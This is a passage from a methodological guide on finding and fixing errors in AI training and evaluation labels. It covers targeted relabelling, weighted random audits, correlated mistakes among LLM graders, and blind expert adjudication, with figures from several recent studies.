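A team can spot a gap in its guidelines by reading a few disputes, but it needs a model to find less obvious connections between items. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) first separates labels that look clean from labels that look wrong. It then scores the suspect images by how much correcting them should improve the classifier, has an expert relabel the top group, retrains and repeats. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) also includes unlabelled items, and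 estimates when another label on an already labelled example would improve the classifier more than a first label on a new one.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to preference data. The labels under review came from GPT-4o, which picked the answer it judged better in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices and sorted the pairs by the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A large positive difference means the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the other pairs, and a large negative one means the reward model scored the answer GPT-4o rejected much higher.

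RLTHF automatically reverses the labels at the very bottom of this list, assuming that nearly all of them are wrong, and sends people the pairs just above. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times by default, and on the pairs whose labels look safe. Software then sorts everything again, and people label another batch.

The table gives the results for HH-RLHF (the public preference set mentioned earlier) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The win rate is how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred a chatbot trained on the labels to the same chatbot before preference training.

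| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with a human label in RLTHF | 6% | 7% |
| Reward model's accuracy, GPT-4o labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model's accuracy, RLTHF | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

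Labelling in several rounds improved results by up to 4.2% over labelling the same number of pairs at once, which suggests that the reward model learned something from each batch about similar pairs. Very small batches brought no clear further benefit. But choosing the right pairs helped very little by itself. When the researchers stopped repeating the human labels and leaving out the doubtful pairs, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

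Software supplied the "human" labels in this experiment by looking them up in the public datasets, after Xu and colleagues had altered many of them. They had trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed every label it disputed (25% of HH-RLHF, or about 40,000 pairs, and 20% of TL;DR), and treated the result as the truth. Labels changed to agree with one reward model are presumably easier for another to learn, so the accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers defend the reversals by noting that a chatbot trained on the altered HH-RLHF labels had a win rate of 55.7%, against 51.0% with the originals, though Claude made those judgments too. The experiment is good evidence that targeted review beats random review, but much weaker evidence that 6% of the human labels work as well as all of them.

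### Why low confidence sometimes sends an item to a person

RLTHF sends reviewers the pairs on which the reward model clearly disagrees with the label. Many other systems send reviewers the items on which the AI is least confident. These rules are compatible because they protect different labels.

Reviewers should first check the labels that are most likely to be wrong. A confident objection from the AI is strong evidence against an annotator's label. But when nobody has labelled the item, the AI's own verdict will become the label unless a person steps in, and low confidence is a reason to doubt that verdict.

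The table keeps the assumptions of the earlier one on disputes, with an annotator who is right 95% of the time.

| Grader's confidence | No human label yet: chance the AI's label is wrong | Grader disputes a human label: chance the human label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 7% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 84% |

*Learning to defer* methods decide, item by item, whether to use a model's answer or pass the item to a person. Selective prediction estimates only whether the model is likely to be right, while these methods also estimate whether the person would do better. This matters because an item that is hard for the model may also be hard for people.

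Jain and colleagues tested a simple version at Google DeepMind in 2025, using the AI fact-checker described earlier. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each with a reference label of accurate or inaccurate from high-quality human raters. The fact-checker rated every sentence, and 475 people recruited online gave each sentence about 5.5 ratings on average. These people worked without AI help and weren't selected for skill at fact-checking.

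The combined system used the AI's rating if the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and the majority human rating otherwise. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Sentences | AI | Human majority | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| 280 with AI confidence of 0.62 or below | 60.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Other 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% | 92.4% |

The AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points on the 280 sentences, while the human majority's fell by only 11. If human accuracy had fallen as much as the AI's, giving these sentences to people would have made the results worse.

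The gain was small for the work involved. Using human ratings instead of the AI's on the 280 sentences took roughly 1,540 ratings and produced about 30 more correct labels, or about one for every 51 ratings. The 1.6-point gain is also probably a little too high, because the researchers chose 0.62 for being among the best thresholds on these same sentences. The gain doesn't depend on that exact value, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. In a later round with more practised raters, the combined system reached 90.3% at the same threshold, but that round used the same sentences, so it doesn't show how well the threshold would work on new ones.

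The same figures support the reverse order when a human label already exists. Suppose the majority ratings were the existing labels and the fact-checker objected to some of those labels. If the fact-checker's errors were unrelated to the majority's within each confidence group, about 72% of the objections made with confidence above 0.62 would be right, compared with 38% of the rest. A team checking human labels should therefore start with the high-confidence objections, although a team deciding which sentences to give to people should pick the ones where the fact-checker's confidence is low.

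### Ignorance and disagreement

In September 2026, Lail published a method for separating uncertainty due to a grader's limited information from uncertainty due to real disagreement among people. A team can use it to buy expert labels where they will reduce the first kind.

The grader first predicts how a group of annotators would divide on an item. The method counts this prediction as a certain number of labels, called the prediction's *trust*. It estimates this number from the labels already collected. Suppose the grader predicts that 70% of annotators would choose A, and the trust is 5. The prediction then counts as 3.5 labels for A and 1.5 for B. If two annotators both choose B, the totals become 3.5 each, so the new estimate is an even split, based on the equivalent of 7 labels.

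A second item might also have an expected even split, but based on evidence worth 15 labels. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is the same for both because it depends only on the split. Another label would teach the team more about the first item. Under squared error, its expected value is

G / (n + 1)²,

where n is the total evidence and G is the chance that two annotators drawn from the expected split would disagree. G is 0.5 for both items, so a new label is worth 0.5/64 on the first and 0.5/256 on the second, or four times as much.

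Lail tested several rules for choosing items on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, a hundred crowdworkers had said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail revealed between 0 and 10 of these labels per pair, then used each rule to pick a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. A rule's score is how much closer the predicted label splits moved to the real ones, added up over the chosen pairs.

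| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy | 8.2 |

Ranking by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than choosing at random. But picking the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as Lail's method, because the fitted trust was nearly the same for every pair, about five labels, so only the number of real labels distinguished the pairs. Lail had also planned to feature a different comparison, which used the formula above. That formula removed 12.7 units of error, and its lead over entropy could be due to chance.

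Counting the human labels on each item takes almost no work, so a team should try it before fitting a model. It helps only if the counts differ. When they do, reviewers should normally see a dispute over one annotator's label before a dispute over a label that three annotators agreed on. When every disputed item has one human label and the grader is equally trustworthy on all of them, Lail's method gives almost the same order as entropy.

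### Errors that never enter the queue

Reordering the queue can't reveal errors that the annotator and the grader share, because the grader never objects to them. A grader with different biases might object. To find out how many such errors remain, the team needs the random audit introduced earlier, which includes undisputed items.

The audit doesn't have to sample every item at the same rate, as long as software sets each item's chance of selection before anyone knows the expert's ruling, and records it. An item with a 10% chance then stands for ten items, and one with a 2% chance stands for fifty. The estimated number of errors is

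sum of 1/π over the audited labels that turn out to be wrong,

where π is the label's chance of selection. Every label needs a chance above zero, because a label that could never be selected has nothing to represent it.

Suppose a team has 20,000 human labels. As in the earlier cost example, the grader disputes 2,000 of them, and 720 of those are wrong. The team suspects that the annotators and the grader both favour long answers, so it divides the 18,000 undisputed labels into two groups and draws 300 at random from each.

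| Undisputed labels | Number | Chance of selection | Errors found in 300 | Each error stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is much longer | 3,000 | 10% | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| All others | 15,000 | 2% | 6 | 50 | 300 |

The team estimates 540 missed errors, with a rough 95% interval of 290 to 790. If it ignored the weights and treated the 600 labels as one sample, it would find 5% of them wrong and estimate 900. The weighted estimate implies that the dataset contains about 1,260 errors, and reviewing every objection would have revealed only 57% of them.

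Sampling the suspicious group at five times the rate of the rest gave the team a better estimate for that group, which it needs to judge whether the bias is real. But it made the overall total slightly less precise, with a standard error of about 128, compared with about 122 if the team had sampled all 18,000 labels at the same rate. Sampling the suspicious group at about twice the rate of the rest would have given the most precise estimate of the total, with a standard error of about 117.

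Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that sampling groups at uneven rates increased error much more. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 audited answers, taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the model's estimated accuracy. Sampling in proportion to group size reduced this to 2.46 points. Most of the answers fell into a few groups, so the equal split used too many audits on the small ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues also warn that concentrating audits on low-confidence answers without correcting for the imbalance can understate the errors among confident ones.

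*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* sets the sampling rates automatically. The method samples uniformly until it has at least 30 human labels. It then estimates how unpredictable the human label is for each kind of item and audits the unpredictable kinds more often, while keeping a fixed minimum chance of selection. In simulations, it needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform sampling for the same precision. Auditing the items on which the LLM judges disagreed most did much worse than uniform sampling, so disagreement between graders is a poor basis for choosing which items to audit.

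The method also gets some information from items that nobody audits. It predicts the human label for every item from the judges' verdicts and adds a weighted correction wherever it has a real label:

prediction + (R/π) × (human label − prediction).

R is 1 for an audited item and 0 otherwise. Since R/π averages 1, errors in the prediction cancel out on average. To count wrong labels, a team would replace the human label in this formula with 1 if the expert finds an error and 0 if not.

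"Anytime-valid" means the team can check the result after every batch and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow this, because each extra look is another chance to stop on a misleading result. In a test on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the method was used to estimate how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people. It needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to ten percentage points, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

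Stopping early is valuable because audits find few errors for the money. At $10 each, the 600 reviews in the example cost $6,000, and correcting the 30 errors they found saves only $1,800. The remaining $4,200 is the price of the estimate, which is worth paying only if the team will act on it, for example by rewriting its guidelines, retraining its annotators or replacing the grader.

Experts' mistakes matter more in an audit than in the queue, because most audited labels are correct. If 3% of the labels are wrong and an expert errs on 5% of items, the expert will report errors in about 7.7% of the labels, and most of those reports will be false. A second expert should therefore review every apparent error blind before the team counts it. If the two experts' mistakes are unrelated, the second review brings the measured rate back to about 3% and adds only about 46 reviews to the 600.

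The team should also send experts a small random sample of the objections it would normally ignore or override. In the cost example, the team ignored 1,000 objections because only 15% of them were likely to be right. If experts never see any of these, the team won't notice if a new grader or a new group of annotators raises that figure to 40%. Sending a random 5% of them to an expert costs $500 and would usually reveal a change that large.

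## When does a second AI opinion help, and when does it repeat the same bias?

Before sending a disputed label to an expert, many teams ask another model. This usually costs a few cents at most and takes seconds. If the second grader also objects, the human label looks more likely to be wrong, but how much more likely depends on whether the two graders tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two graders and one label

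Suppose an annotator and two graders are each right 95% of the time. After one grader objects to a label, the label has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the second grader also objects, that chance rises to 95% when the graders' errors are unrelated, but stays at 50% when they always err on the same items.

The *error correlation*, φ, measures where a pair of graders falls between these extremes. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. When both graders have error rate e, the second repeats each of the first one's mistakes with probability e + φ(1 − e).

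| Error correlation | Second grader repeats a mistake of the first | Label wrong if both object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.21 | 25% | 79% |
| 0.44 | 47% | 68% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

The two middle values come from studies of real graders, discussed below. In the earlier cost example, overriding was the cheapest choice above 78.3%. Two objections would barely justify an override at a correlation of 0.21, but at 0.44 the label should go to an expert. The calculation assumes that the annotator's mistakes are unrelated to those of the graders, so the true figures may differ.

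A second grader that sides with the annotator gives more dependable evidence. Because the two graders are equally accurate, their opposing verdicts cancel out, and the chance that the label is wrong returns to its initial 5%. This is true at any correlation below 1. At a correlation of 0.44, the second grader would side with the annotator in 28% of disputes, and the team could ignore the first grader's objections in those cases.

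The blind adjudication by Li and colleagues fits this pattern. JEV disputed the labels on 75 JudgeBench items, and GPT-6 sided with the label on 60 of them. The adjudicator overturned none of those 60 labels and only one of the other 15. GPT-6 was therefore useful for dismissing JEV's bad objections, but its agreement with JEV was poor evidence that a label was wrong.

### How many votes a panel is worth

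Some teams ask a whole panel of models and take the majority verdict. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄],

where k is the number of graders and φ̄ is their average error correlation. With no correlation, nine graders are worth nine votes. With any positive correlation, the total can never exceed 1/φ̄, however many graders the team adds.

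In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets come from ChaosNLI, where the reference label is the majority view of 100 annotators, and the fourth is RewardBench.

| Dataset | Effective votes from nine models | Panel's accuracy | Best single model | Predicted panel accuracy with independent errors |
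|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the best single model beat the panel, because weaker models that shared the same mistakes outvoted it. A team needs trusted labels to identify the best model, but a modest number of expert rulings may help more than eight extra graders. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes helped little. The reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy.

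All nine models gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, but that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the models' errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02%. "Wrong" here means only that the models disagreed with most annotators, so some of the 29 items may be ambiguous. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

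Changing the prompt's wording barely changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason before answering raised it from 0.39 to 0.46, so a team can't assume that more reasoning makes graders more independent.

Kohli also estimated that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the models. This estimate treats annotators as random draws from a large crowd. A small team trained together on the same guidelines may share more mistakes.

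Several of these models are now old, and the correlation depends on the panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent votes. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the graders share, since the average correlation doesn't show this. The pattern matters because a majority vote can correct a mistake that three graders in ten make, but not one that eight make.

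### Choosing a different kind of model

A second grader from another company may still make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Using more accurate models for both graders should therefore reduce errors, but the two may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

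The benefit of choosing a second model from a different family varies widely. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average error correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. The gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger on RewardBench, at 0.11. Yang and colleagues found a bigger effect when they checked which answers followed instructions. Models from the same family were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat an error than models from another family (95% interval, 8 to 29 points). If price and accuracy are equal, a team should pick the model from the other family, but it still needs to measure the correlation.

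It also matters which model wrote the answer. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. A grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The team should therefore give less weight to a grader's objection when it favours an answer from a model made by the same company.

Even a different type of grader may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with JEV, which returns a verdict without text, on grading against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort, and cascades of the two kinds of grader gained little. A second grader of JEV's type, from another vendor, gave similar results. Li and colleagues had gained 0.9 points from a cascade of JEV and GPT-6 on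 pairs of answers, so the value of a second model depends on the task as well as the models.

The paper can't establish which of several causes produced the shared errors. One possible cause is a convention that the human raters followed but nobody wrote into the criteria. If so, every model given the criteria will differ from the raters in the same way, and rewriting the criteria would help more than adding another grader.

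### How JABER accounts for shared bias

JABER, by Yang and colleagues, estimates the bias along with the label and chooses among five actions. In the table, c, d and u are again the costs of a wrong label, a final ruling and an unresolved item.

| Action | What happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The current label becomes final | c × P(label wrong) |
| Inspect | Another judge supports or opposes the label, which stays in place | Price of the judgment + expected loss from the best next action |
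| Relabel | A judge gives a new label, which replaces the old one if they differ | Price of the label + expected loss from the best next action |
| Arbitrate | A further judge gives the final label | d + c × P(arbiter wrong) |
| Leave unresolved | The case ends without a label | u |

Unlike the earlier rule, JABER lets the arbiter's accuracy vary with the shared bias. It also calculates the next action for each possible reply, up to a limit on the number of further judgments, and chooses the action with the lowest expected total loss.

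JABER's main idea is to keep a *joint belief*, a table of probabilities for every combination of label correctness and bias. Suppose an annotator chose the longer of two answers and a grader objected, leaving the label as likely to be right as wrong. The team thinks there is a 25% chance that further judges will favour length on this item. The probability that a judge supports the label is

σ(±w + s),

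where σ is the logistic function, w is how well judges can tell right from wrong, and s is the push from the bias. The sign is plus for a right label and minus for a wrong one. Using values from the paper, w is 1, and s is 2 if the bias is present and 0 if not.

| Situation | Probability at the start | Chance that a judge supports the label | Probability after two judges support it |
|---|---|---|---|
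| Label right, no length bias | 37.5% | 73% | 49.1% |
| Label right, length bias | 12.5% | 95% | 27.8% |
| Label wrong, no length bias | 37.5% | 27% | 6.7% |
| Label wrong, length bias | 12.5% | 73% | 16.4% |

The last column is each starting probability multiplied twice by the chance of support, then rescaled so that the four results add up to 100%. The label now has a 77% chance of being right.

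If the team ignored the bias, it would assume that judges support correct labels 73% of the time and wrong ones 27% of the time, and it would put the chance that this label is correct at 88%. At the earlier prices, accepting the label would cost $7.15 on average, less than the $13 for an expert. Under the joint belief, which accounts for the bias, accepting costs $13.82 on average, so the team should send the label to the expert.

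More judgments make the mistake of ignoring bias worse. Suppose the label is wrong and the bias leads judges to support it 73% of the time. After 15 judgments, 11 of them in support, the calculation that ignores bias gives a 99.9% chance that the label is right, while the joint belief gives 75%. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the bias is stronger than the judges' ability to tell right from wrong, the calculation that ignores bias becomes almost certain of a wrong label as judgments accumulate.

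The joint belief stays at about 75% because judges support a right label when there is no bias exactly as often as they support a wrong label when there is bias. The first situation was three times as likely as the second at the start, and more inspections can't change that ratio. The exact tie depends on the values chosen, but even when the two rates are only close, telling the situations apart can take very many inspections.

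A blind new label can help if length affects it less. Suppose the team asks for one after the two supporting inspections. With the paper's values for Relabel, the new label would match the old label 77% of the time if the old label is right and there is no bias, but only 40% of the time if the old label is wrong and the bias is present.

- With a probability of 70%, the new label matches. The chance that it is right rises to 88%, and accepting it costs $6.92 on average.
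- With a probability of 30%, it differs. The old label is then about as likely to be right as wrong, and the case goes to an expert for $13.

At $1.40 for the new label, the expected total is $10.12, or $2.88 less than going straight to the expert.

All of this depends on knowing how strong the bias is, which a team would have to estimate from cases with trusted labels. JABER also assumes that the bias stays the same throughout a case.

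In simulations where errors were expensive, tracking the probabilities of a wrong label and of bias jointly rather than separately reduced total cost by a modest 4.65% on average over 25 settings. In a related test that varied the limit on further judgments, joint tracking made no difference when the limit was one or two. A team that gets only one or two extra opinions can therefore probably use a simpler calculation, as long as it doesn't treat those opinions as independent.

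### The FEVER test

Yang and colleagues also tested JABER with real models on FEVER, a set of factual claims that Wikipedia either supports or refutes. They gave 32 of 40 claims a correct initial label and the other 8 a wrong one. The models used for Inspect and Relabel, Qwen-Flash and Qwen-Plus, both read a background text that could contain a false statement. The arbiter, a DeepSeek model, searched for its own evidence and never saw the background text. No person took part in the decisions.

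| Method | Wrong final labels out of 40 | Average fee, in thousandths of a yuan |
|---|---|---|
| JABER | 0 | 0.88 |
| Best fixed order of checks | 0 | 0.88 |
| Relabel, then arbitrate if the labels differ | 0 | 1.27 |
| Send every claim to the arbiter | 0 | 2.64 |
| JABER without the bias terms | 1 | 0.58 |
| Always accept the new label | 1 | 0.67 |

The fixed order of checks used JABER's joint belief to decide when to stop, but set the order of Inspect and Relabel in advance. It took the same steps as JABER on all 40 claims, so choosing the next check case by case gained nothing here. The simple rule of relabelling and then arbitrating any difference also made no errors, and cost only about 0.0004 yuan more per claim.

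Forty claims are too few to separate these methods on accuracy. A method that makes no errors on 40 claims could still have a true error rate of up to about 7%. The cost ranking also depends on the penalties used. The researchers chose the main penalties on a separate set of 16 claims, partly because JABER did well there. With lower penalties, JABER cost 19% more than the version that tracks the two probabilities separately.

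The arbiter was right on all 40 claims by itself, so much of the success is probably due to it. One claim stated that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The book was published that day, so the initial label, "refuted", was correct. The background text gave September 22, which led both Inspect and Relabel to favour "supported". Relabel changed the label to "supported", and JABER gave the new label a 76% chance of being right. JABER still sent the case to the arbiter, which found the right date and restored the original label. A majority vote among the models that had read the background text would have overruled the correct label.

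The evidence a grader reads also mattered in another test, which used health questions with two conflicting reference passages. Qwen-Flash's new labels were right 92.5% of the time when it read only the passage that supported the right answer, and 80% of the time when it read both. A real team wouldn't know which passage to select, so the higher figure is optimistic. But giving a second grader a better source may help more than switching to another model that reads the same text.

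### When further judgments don't help

Two of the paper's tests on public datasets give reason not to rely on more AI opinions. The first used adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a test of whether graders prefer the answer that follows the instruction. A small reward model chose an answer in each pair, and six other scoring models then judged the same pair. They supported wrong initial choices 68.5% of the time and right ones 68.8%, so a supporting judgment multiplies the odds that a label is right by only 1.004, compared with 2.7 for an unbiased judge in the longer-answer example. When getting another judgment was counted as a loss 5% as large as an error, accepting the initial label immediately gave a lower total loss. Only 18 of the initial choices were wrong, so the 68.5% is a rough estimate, and stronger graders might do better.

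The second test used LLMJudge, in which graders rate how relevant 4,423 passages are to 25 search questions, on a scale from 0 to 3. Three follow-up graders supported correct initial ratings 17 points more often than wrong ones, so they helped to detect errors. But the replacement ratings came from another, probably weaker model and contained more errors overall than the initial ratings. Using the follow-up verdicts to decide when to switch to the replacement lowered the error rate by 0.7 points compared with taking the most common rating among the initial and follow-up graders, and the 95% interval included zero.

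On a four-point scale, knowing that a rating is wrong still leaves three ratings that could be right. A team can therefore use a grader to choose which labels an expert should read without letting it replace any of them. The team should measure separately how well the grader finds wrong labels and how well it corrects them.

A human arbiter did much better in a third dataset of expert-reviewed science items. On 76 items where two experts had agreed, a third independent expert gave the same answer on 75 and was 11 to 25 points more accurate than the six AI graders tested. Items on which two experts agree are easier than typical disputes, and the experts may share conventions that the AI graders lack.

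### Three models audit HH-RLHF

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* also audited the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated how likely each human label was, with and without first reading a similar labelled pair. The filter flagged the 450 pairs where the similar examples had an unusual effect on the estimate. The researchers then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged pair beside the similar pair that most contradicted it, and asked whether either label was wrong.

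They repeated this step with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. As a further check, they asked three other models which answer in each pair was better. The last column shows how often those models disagreed with the human label.

| Group of test pairs | Number | Other models disagreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Errors confirmed by Gemini | 191 | 73% to 83% |
| Errors confirmed by at least two of the three | 118 | 79% to 91% |
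| Errors confirmed by all three | 38 | 87% to 95% |
| Flagged by the filter but cleared by Gemini | 275 | 53% to 61% |
| All test pairs | 8,548 | 35% to 39% |

The 191 errors include some similar pairs that the filter hadn't flagged, so not all of them come from the 450. At least 20 of the 118 errors in the second row were not among Gemini's 191, so a second model agreed with at most about half of Gemini's findings.

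The three models agreed less than the table might suggest. Any two gave the same verdict on 60% to 68% of the cases, but random verdicts would still have matched on 53% to 57%, given how often each model found an error: 38% of cases for Gemini, 35% for Llama and 25% for Claude. The paper attributes the differences to how strict each model was before calling a label wrong. If so, the number of errors a team finds in the dataset depends heavily on which model it uses.

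The high disagreement rates in the last column are also weaker evidence than they appear. Two of the three models in this check belong to the Qwen3.5 family, as does the model behind the filter. All three disagreed with the human label on more than half of the pairs that Gemini had cleared, so part of the effect comes from how the filter selects pairs. The paper acknowledges that the arbiters and the other models may agree partly because language models share the same assumptions.

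Some of the errors are plain to any reader. In one pair, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive, and the human labeler chose an answer that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that recommends taking the bus. But the paper reports no human check of the 191, the 118 or even the 38, yet the researchers reversed 142 test labels on Gemini's verdict alone to create a "repaired" version of the test set. An expert who charges $10 a review could check all 118 majority findings for $1,180.

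## How should an expert settle the dispute?

An expert who rules on a disputed label should judge the item itself, and not which of the two earlier judges sounds more convincing. In the lease example, the expert should read the clause and both summaries before learning that a grader prefers B because A omits the fee. A procedure that works this way has five steps:

1. Software removes the human label, the grader's verdict and any rationale from the item, and puts the two answers in random order.
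2. It mixes in some items that nobody disputed.
3. The expert rules alone, and can answer that neither label is correct.
4. Once the software has stored that ruling, it reveals the human label and the objection. The expert records why the label was wrong, if it was, and may change the ruling. The software keeps both versions.
5. If a second expert has judged the same item, the two compare rulings only after both have finished.

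### Hiding the label and the verdict

In the blind adjudication by Li and colleagues, every item carried a meaningless number that only the analysis software could match to the original label. Annotators could use reference works, calculators and their own code, but not AI assistants. Without that ban, an expert who asked a chatbot for help might get an answer that repeats the grader's opinion.

The safest way to keep information from the expert is to leave it out of the file. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of one language model's factual answers, gave its outside annotator a form that omitted the name of the experimental condition and the result of an automatic check. Telling the annotator to ignore a visible column would have been a much weaker safeguard.

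Some projects hide only the source of each label, so that the arbiter can't favour a trusted source. *Peerify* (2026), a test of how well AI systems verify claims in peer reviews, showed a human arbiter two conflicting labels in random order, without saying that one came from GPT-5-mini and the other from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The arbiter chose GPT-5-mini's label in about 49% of disputes, Claude's in about 41%, and a third label in the rest. Showing both labels reveals nothing new when only two are possible, but when there are many, it may keep the arbiter from thinking of a third.

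Experts can misapply a definition even when the labels are hidden from them, and they can all make the same mistake. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), three annotators who didn't see the automatic label judged whether an AI system had taken an answer from a supplied passage or from its own memory. Their majority verdict differed from the label on 20 items, and on 18 of those they chose "memory" where the label was "passage". According to the paper, people read a plainly false answer as the model's own mistake, even when it faithfully repeats a false passage.

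### Adding items that nobody disputed

An expert who sees only disputed items may come to expect errors. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical experts to rule on 834 sections of chatbot answers to medical questions. In 95% of these sections, the first annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. The experts found an error in about 85% of their judgments. Most of those errors may be real, but the experts didn't review a random sample of other sections, so we can't tell how often they would have found errors in ordinary ones.

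Undisputed items provide that comparison. They work best when the team already knows the right answer, for example when a lease clause states the fee plainly. In *CARF* (2026), a project on screening scientific articles, an AI checker flagged 11 of 14 labels that the researchers already knew to be wrong. But it also flagged 40% of all the articles, and flagging that share at random would have caught five or six of the 14.

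Experts can be tested the same way. At $10 a review, adding 20 items with known answers to a batch of 100 disputes costs $200. An expert who is right 95% of the time would miss four or more of the 20 in fewer than 2% of batches, so four misses are a good reason to check that expert's other rulings.

### Ruling alone, with room for "neither"

Experts should rule before discussing the case, because discussion hides how reliable each of them is alone. In the audit by Nahum and colleagues, discussion raised agreement from 75.7% to 93.2%. Only the first figure shows how much a ruling by one expert would have depended on the choice of expert. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* also reports agreement before discussion: 84% when annotators chose between two labels and 68% when they chose among five.

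The form also needs answers other than A and B. In the adjudication by Li and colleagues, 36 of the 183 final rulings were that both answers were acceptable, that neither was, or that the annotator could not tell. Without these options, the form would have forced an arbitrary choice in about a fifth of the rulings. The team should record the three answers separately because they call for different actions. If both answers are acceptable, the item is a tie. If neither is, the item may be worth dropping. "Cannot tell" may mean that the item needs a different expert.

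### How strongly a suggestion influences people

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured how far people move towards an AI suggestion. Crowdworkers read 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and marked which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, this majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. When other annotators saw GPT-4's picks first, their majority chose 81% to 87% of them.

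Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 with them, though some of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's labels hadn't changed. The number of quotes that annotators labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

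These annotators saw the suggestion before they had formed a view, while an objection arrives after someone has decided. *WhoSaidIt* deliberately showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgment. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

Comments can still sway experts who decide first. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts judged each section, read comments from the first annotators and GPT-5, and could then revise their judgment. They initially found no error in 22% of judgments, but after reading the comments they changed more than a third of those to "error", mostly a minor one. In another 12%, they first said they needed to do research, then called nearly all of those errors after reading the comments. Some of these changes were surely improvements, but nobody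 knew the right answers, so we can't tell how many. Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could mislead an adjudicator.

Professional fact-checkers also reviewed the same sections and saw the comments, but they had to find published evidence before giving a final answer. They changed only about a fifth of their initial "no error" judgments. This suggests that looking for evidence makes people less likely to give way to a comment, though the two groups' different training could also explain the difference.

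None of these studies measured how often people abandon their own correct label after reading a false objection. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew when the AI was wrong.

### DeepMind's test of nine displays

Jain and colleagues tested what to show people who check an AI fact-checker's uncertain cases. They ran ten parallel experiments, each with a different group of about 72 online raters. One group worked without help. Eight groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output: its search results, the quotes it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw a debate, with one AI argument that the sentence being checked was accurate and another that it was not.

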